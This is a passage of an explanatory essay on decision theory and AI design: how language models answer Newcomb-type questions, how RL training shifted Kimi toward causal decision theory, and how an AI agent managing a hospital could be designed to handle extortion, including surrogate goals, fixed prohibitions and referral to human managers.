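When asked directly, some models choose FDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named it the correct theory in 100 out of 100 answers. If these models applied FDT consistently, they would take Left in Bomb whenever the forecast depended on how they would respond to a bomb.

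But they probably would not be so consistent. In an informal test described in an online discussion, Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem under the standard wording. It took only one after the tester added an instruction to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. An agent that followed FDT would take one box under either wording. Another informal test, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, found that all the models it covered took one box, though its author describes it as only an exploration.

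Some of the attitude questions are also hard to interpret. In an example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a programmer asks an AI assistant whether it has any concerns about her machine learning program. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent whose behavior fits CDT better than EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But a model could also answer "No" on the grounds that an assistant doesn't have to mention everything it notices.

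### Training can change a model's decision theory

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* also shows how a developer could change these attitudes without meaning to. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score. In the experiment, Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it lost 1 point and the other gained 2.

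Two copies that reason in the same way do better if they both cooperate, but the training rewarded defection. It collected 16 attempts at each problem, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose that eight attempts cooperate and eight defect:

- An attempt that cooperates meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so it averages (7 × 1 − 8 × 1)/15, or about −0.07.
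- An attempt that defects meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, so it averages (8 × 2 + 7 × 0)/15, or about 1.07.

The group's average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. The same happens with any mixture of cooperation and defection, so the model drifts towards always defecting, even though that scores 0 and always cooperating would score 1.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating with a copy of oneself is irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 answers. However, when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no all 20 times before training and all 20 times after.

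The experiment deliberately used a simple set-up that made the effect easy to observe. Developers are unlikely to train their models on exactly this game, and the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in more realistic training with several agents. If the change carried over to threats, a model that would have refused a blackmailer might start paying. The experiment didn't test this, since it measured only Kimi's play in prisoner's dilemmas and its statements about decision theory.

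## How should an AI system be designed to act under threat?

Developers influence how their models make decisions, sometimes without meaning to. If a developer could choose a model's decision rule, which one should it be? Schwarz considers this question in *On Functional Decision Theory* by imagining an engineer who wants to build an agent that gains as much utility as possible over its lifetime.

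Unlike the agent who sees a bomb, the engineer chooses the rule before anyone has examined the agent, so her choice can still affect the forecast. Even if she thinks CDT is the correct theory of rational action, she might do better to install a different one.

### Why the answer depends on the environment

No decision rule is best in every environment. Schwarz imagines a world where someone punishes FDT agents by offering them only bad options, while offering CDT agents great ones. An engineer in that world would be wise not to build an FDT agent.

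Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, because their claims for FDT cover only "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on nothing but the agent's behaviour. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The problem looks fair by the informal definition, because the punishment depends only on behaviour. But an FDT agent will always match the copy and lose, while a CDT agent might not. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as unfair to FDT. They would compare the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result when the punisher has a copy of the CDT agent instead, but they don't know how to construct such counterparts in general.

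Schwarz's Procreation case is harder to dismiss, because nobody in it punishes anyone. A man deciding whether to have children knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose life without children is worth 100 to him, life with them 60, and never existing 0. Let q be the probability that his father followed FDT, and assume that his father would have had a child even if he hadn't followed it.

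- If FDT recommends having children, the man exists and is miserable, which is worth 60.
- If FDT recommends not having them, he exists only if his father followed some other rule, so this is worth (1 − q) × 100.

FDT therefore recommends having children if q is above 40%. A follower of CDT reasons that he already exists, so he has no children and gets 100.

A commenter objected that the story is inconsistent if every generation is certain to have followed FDT, because the first ancestor would have had no FDT-following father and so no reason to have children. Schwarz answered that the connection between father and son is only probable, and that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

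I think the answer depends on how much the engineer controls. If she designs only the son, she should give him CDT, since the father has already made his choice. But if she has to give father and son the same rule, CDT would leave the father childless. The developer of an AI model is closer to the second situation, because every copy of the model follows the same rule.

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* adds a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The agent again chooses between an opaque box and both boxes, but the demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she found that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, which leaves people who would one-box in the original problem with $1,000 and those who would two-box with $1,001,000. If the demon never errs in either problem, a disposition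 to one-box in the original gains $999,000 there and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge. The engineer should choose the disposition that suits whichever problem is more common.

One reader replied that vengeful demons are rare, whereas we face versions of Newcomb's problem all the time, whenever people judge our character to decide how far to trust us. Schwarz suspects that these everyday cases look like Newcomb's problem only if we assume that people care about nothing but money or prison years. People also care about integrity, their reputation and doing the right thing.

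### Would the agent rewrite itself?

An engineer who installs CDT in an agent that can change its own code may not have a CDT agent for long. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, notes that a CDT agent would choose to overwrite its code to prepare for Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an FDT agent wouldn't want to change itself, at least in fair problems. Even after receiving a blackmail letter, it wouldn't want to switch briefly to CDT in order to pay, because an agent that would do so is a tempting target.

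This suggests that a capable agent would turn itself into one that follows policies, whatever decision theory its engineer had installed. But a CDT agent would make only part of that change. Suppose an extortionist steals a copy of the agent's code on Monday, and the agent gets the chance to rewrite itself on Tuesday. Nothing the agent does on Tuesday can alter the stolen copy, so by CDT it gains nothing by committing to refuse an extortionist who relies on that copy. It would rewrite itself to refuse only extortionists who predict its behavior from what they learn after the change. An agent that had followed FDT from the start would refuse both kinds of extortionist.

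Like other causal decision theorists, Schwarz thinks it can be rational to bind oneself to one-box but not to decide to one-box. He thinks someone who has bound herself blindly carries out her plan when the time comes, without making a decision. Because of cases like Newcomb's Revenge, he thinks we can't say whether people should bind themselves this way if they have no particular reason to expect either that problem or Newcomb's Problem.

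### What is different about software

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, expects machine intelligence to change how well agents can make commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another. Someone with a copy of an AI agent can show it a blackmail threat a thousand times and count how often it pays, while someone predicting whether a person would pay mostly has to guess.

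A policy of refusing threats is more valuable when extortionists can predict the AI system's behavior well, since they can find out in advance that a threat would fail. Good predictions also make any exception to the policy easier to find. But outsiders often have no copy of the system to test, because many developers keep their models private and a company that uses a model may give it instructions that nobody else sees. An extortionist can then judge the system only by what it has done before.

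Clifton points out that making agents transparent to each other can either reduce or increase the danger of commitment races. A country that monitors its rival closely is likely to notice if the rival starts to build a doomsday device. But a driver has less reason to throw out her steering wheel if the other driver can't see her do it.

Software might also let two sides settle a dispute without fighting. Suppose two countries want a territory that they can't divide and that is worth 100 to each. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would lose 20 from the fighting itself. On average, war is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to the second. If both trust a computer simulation of the war, they can run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. This is worth 60 to the first country and 40 to the second on average, because neither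 suffers the losses of war. Clifton adapts this idea from the political scientist Robert Powell. The countries would still need some way to make the loser accept the result.

An engineer can also choose what an AI agent cares about. Wei Dai's selfish agent took Right in Bomb because she cared nothing for her copies, and he saw no reason to give an AI such values. An agent that doesn't mind which copy suffers a loss has less reason to abandon a good policy when the loss falls on it. Training might still make an agent somewhat selfish, for example by making it care about its own reward. More importantly, when someone threatens an AI agent, the loss will usually fall on people, not the agent. Making the agent indifferent to its own fate doesn't settle whether it should refuse to give in when others would suffer for it.

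### One extortion attempt

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent manage its computer systems and payments. An extortionist has broken into the appointment system and will wipe it unless the agent sends him $100,000. Wiping it would do $1,000,000 of harm, $400,000 to the hospital and $600,000 to its patients. It would also cost the extortionist $50,000, because he would lose his access and risk arrest. The threat is worthwhile for him if the chance that the agent refuses is below 100/150, or about 67%.

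Some extortionists threaten everyone. We assume that the rest know exactly how the agent would respond and threaten it only if it would pay. The table shows how four designs respond to a threat. In the third row, the engineer has made a CDT agent dislike submitting as much as it dislikes losing $2 million.

| Design | $1 million of harm, 5% threaten everyone | $1 million of harm, 30% threaten everyone | $50 million of harm, 5% threaten everyone |
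|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluates each act (CDT or EDT) | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Selects a policy (UDT) | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| CDT with a dislike of submitting | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Fixed ban on paying | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

**Evaluating each act.** This design protects the patients from any extortionist who keeps his word, and the hospital bears the cost. But anyone who tests the agent will find that it pays extortionists. If the developer has sold it to 1,000 hospitals, an extortionist could collect $100,000 from each, or $100 million in total.

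Even CDT can recommend refusing when an agent has so many copies. Schwarz's blackmail victim was certain she would never be in a similar situation again, whereas a widely used agent can expect many more threats against its copies. Refusing once costs an extra $900,000. If news of the refusal deters more than nine later demands for $100,000, refusing saves more than it costs. But the savings go to other hospitals, so the agent will refuse only if it cares about them as well as its own hospital.

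**Selecting a policy.** An agent that follows UDT refuses to pay only when, under its prior, fewer than one in ten extortionists would threaten it without checking its policy first, because refusing then costs less on average than paying. In the table's first case, refusing costs an average of 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000 per extortionist, half the cost of paying. However, the patients bear $30,000 of that, and they would have lost nothing if the agent had paid. The policy does well in all three cases only because we assumed that the agent knows how many extortionists threaten everyone.

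An engineer could give a CDT agent a dislike of submitting, something like the pride that protected Donald from Stormy. Schwarz says that for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. With a CDT agent, the engineer doesn't need to solve FDT's problem of imagining a mathematical function with a different output.

But the strength of the dislike is hard to set. An agent that would sacrifice up to $2 million to avoid submitting still pays when the extortionist threatens $50 million of harm, so anyone who learns the figure can threaten something worse. If the dislike has no limit, the agent will let any number of patients die rather than hand over $1. It also refuses to pay when 30% of extortionists threaten everyone, although paying would then lead to smaller losses on average.

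Schwarz's human example also differs in that Donald gets something he wants when he hurts Stormy along with himself. The hospital doesn't share its agent's pride, so it gets nothing from a refusal except a wiped appointment system.

Caring about others could give the agent a reason to pay, for the sake of the patients, or to refuse, for the sake of the extortionist's future victims.

**Fixed prohibitions.** Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues for training AI systems with absolute constraints, which rule out certain acts however much good they might do. One reason is that a system's calculations may rest on faulty goals. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that we would want an AI to kill millions of people, and a one in a thousand chance that faulty goals would lead it to try. If it does try, faulty goals are about a million times as likely to be the explanation as our wanting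 it to.

A prohibition works best when an extortionist demands the forbidden act itself. An agent that must never turn off patients' ventilators will refuse to do so whatever he threatens, so he gains nothing by threatening something worse. If he carries out his threat, the people he harms bear the loss, because a duty not to kill doesn't require the agent to save them.

The case for a ban on paying ransoms is weaker, as the table's last column suggests. Such a ban may also have loopholes. Barrington warns that a system might look for loopholes in its duties, but an extortionist can look for them too. For instance, he could demand that the hospital buy worthless software from him for $100,000.

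Absolute duties also need a rule about risk, because an agent that refused to take any risk of killing someone could hardly do anything. Barrington suggests multiplying the number of deaths by their probability and rounding the result. If the agent rounds to the nearest 0.01, a 0.4% chance of killing one person counts as zero, so it may take the risk for other benefits. The same chance of killing 1,000 people counts as 4, so the duty still applies. But an agent that took a 0.4% risk of killing one person 100 times would have about a 33% chance of killing someone. Barrington therefore suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk.

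### Tests of surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to make refusal harmless without changing how often the agent pays. Suppose the hospital's agent refuses 20% of demands, and the engineer gives it the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. The extortionist can now threaten to burn $50,000 of his own, which would cost him as much as wiping the system. He expects to gain 0.8 × 100,000 − 0.2 × 50,000 = $70,000 from either threat. The average loss to the hospital and its patients falls from 0.8 × 100,000 + 0.2 × 1,000,000 = $280,000 to $80,000, and the hospital bears all of it.

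Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat surrogate threats like ordinary ones. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a place in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about his business if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The researchers had each model respond to each version 20 times to compare how often it gave in.

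The prompts first had to be adjusted because some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Models also often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as much as to ordinary ones.

The researchers then compared several ways to give a model the surrogate goal:

- **A simple prompt** explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
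- **The three-step method** asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation. In one variant, the researchers gave the model extra training in the rewriting step.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model to respond to surrogate threats as it already responds to ordinary ones.

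Fine-tuning matched the two sets of responses most closely. The three-step method came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method has an advantage in principle. The model sees only an ordinary threat when it makes its final choice, so it can't reason that refusing would be harmless.

A surrogate goal should also leave the rest of the agent's behaviour unchanged. To test this, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, for example in a bush fire. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they didn't. Overall, the researchers favour the three-step method.

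These results come from old models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus), and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. No real threateners took part, so the experiment shows how an agent would respond to a surrogate threat but not whether an extortionist would choose to make one. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real hospital might restore its records from a backup. It isn't clear what the equivalent response would be to someone who threatens to burn his own money.

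### Getting the extortionist to use the surrogate

An extortionist who doubts that the agent cares about burning money will still threaten the appointment system. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests compensating threateners for this doubt. The agent could respond to a threat to burn $45,000 as it would to a threat of an attack that cost the extortionist $50,000. With a 20% chance of refusal, he would expect to gain $71,000 from threatening to burn money and $70,000 from threatening the appointment system. The hospital would make extortion slightly more profitable in order to protect its patients.

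The engineer might also become careless by relying on the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that demands 60% of a resource but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other side would reject any safe Pareto improvement. Similarly, the engineer might let the hospital's agent refuse 60% of demands instead of 20%. An extortionist who ignored the surrogate goal could still expect to gain 0.4 × 100,000 − 0.6 × 50,000 = $10,000. The average loss from his threats would rise from $280,000 to 0.4 × 100,000 + 0.6 × 1,000,000 = $640,000.

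A commenter on the online post of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* expected smart agents to reach deals without devices such as surrogate goals. The commenter pointed to the strategy of giving in to threats just rarely enough that making them isn't worthwhile. Agents using that strategy would still refuse some threats, and a surrogate goal could make those refusals less harmful, so the two ideas could work together.

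### Asking a human

The hospital could deny its agent the authority to pay and have it refer every demand to a manager. She can check whether the extortionist really has access, call the police and take responsibility for a decision that affects patients. The extortionist also has no reason to look for flaws in the agent's reasoning if the agent can't send him money.

But the attacker can still gain by threatening the hospital if he expects the manager to pay. If managers pay 70% of the time, the threat is worth 0.7 × 100,000 − 0.3 × 50,000 = $55,000 to him. The manager's decision then determines whether the patients or the hospital bear the loss. One way to make a commitment, according to Slantchev, is to delegate the choice to someone less tempted to back out. Referring a demand to a frightened manager may instead give the choice to someone more tempted, so the hospital needs a policy for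 its managers too.

Referring the decision to humans also fails when there are no humans to ask. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems wiped out humanity, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to check with humans. The developers would have to word the exception carefully, because a threatener who preferred to deal with the AI alone would have a reason to cut off its communications.

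### When a firm refusal goes wrong

Casper argues that even a superintelligent system could have lasting decision-making flaws that would rarely matter in ordinary use but could lead to obviously bad choices if an adversary exploited them. An agent that always refuses threats is at least predictable, but its policy can still fail in several ways.

The designers may be mistaken about how many extortionists check the agent's policy. If they think 5% threaten everyone without checking and the true figure is 30%, refusing costs an average of $300,000 per extortionist instead of the $50,000 they expected. The patients bear $180,000 of that. An agent could limit the damage by paying extortionists who clearly know nothing about its policy, but then better-informed extortionists would have a reason to pretend ignorance.

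A policy also can't deter people who learn of it too late, as in a commitment race. DiGiovanni considers whether two AI systems could avoid a clash by promising to back down if their demands turn out to be incompatible. But each may fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more, and so prefer to stand firm.

Threats can also be fake. Refusing works well against a bluff, since the extortionist does nothing and the hospital keeps its money. An agent that evaluates each act will pay unless it thinks the threat is more than 90% likely to be a bluff. But someone who wants to harm the hospital can exploit an agent that firmly refuses. Suppose an oxygen supplier sends a genuine bill and warns that it will stop deliveries if the hospital doesn't pay. If an enemy of the hospital alters the message to look like extortion, the agent may refuse to pay and the patients may lose their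 oxygen.

Finally, an agent that counts only its owner's losses will refuse too readily. If the hospital's agent ignores the $600,000 of harm to patients, it will refuse whenever fewer than 25% of extortionists threaten everyone. If it counts all the harm, it should refuse only below 10%. At 20%, refusing costs the hospital an average of $80,000, less than the $100,000 ransom, but costs the patients another $120,000. If the hospital had to compensate its patients in full, refusing would cost it more than the ransom.
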